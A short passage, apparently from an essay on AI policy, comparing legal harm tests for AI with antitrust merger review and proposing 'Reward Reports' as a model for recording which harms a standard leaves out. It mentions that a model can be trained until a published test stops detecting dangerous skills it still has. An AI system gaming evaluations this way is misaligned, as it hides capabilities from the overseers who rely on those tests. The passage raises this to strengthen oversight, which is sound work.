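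The comparison fits AI oversight better than it fits antitrust, because a legal test can become part of a model's training. A developer can keep training a model until a published test no longer detects dangerous skills, though the model may still have them. Companies planning a merger can choose an economist who is likely to support it, but they can't run the merger thousands of times until the predicted price rise disappears.

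Gilbert and colleagues propose that designers keep a "Reward Report", a regularly updated record of what a system optimises, which alternatives they rejected and what would make them reconsider. Legislators could do the same for a harm standard by recording which harms they left out, why, and what evidence would make them add one.
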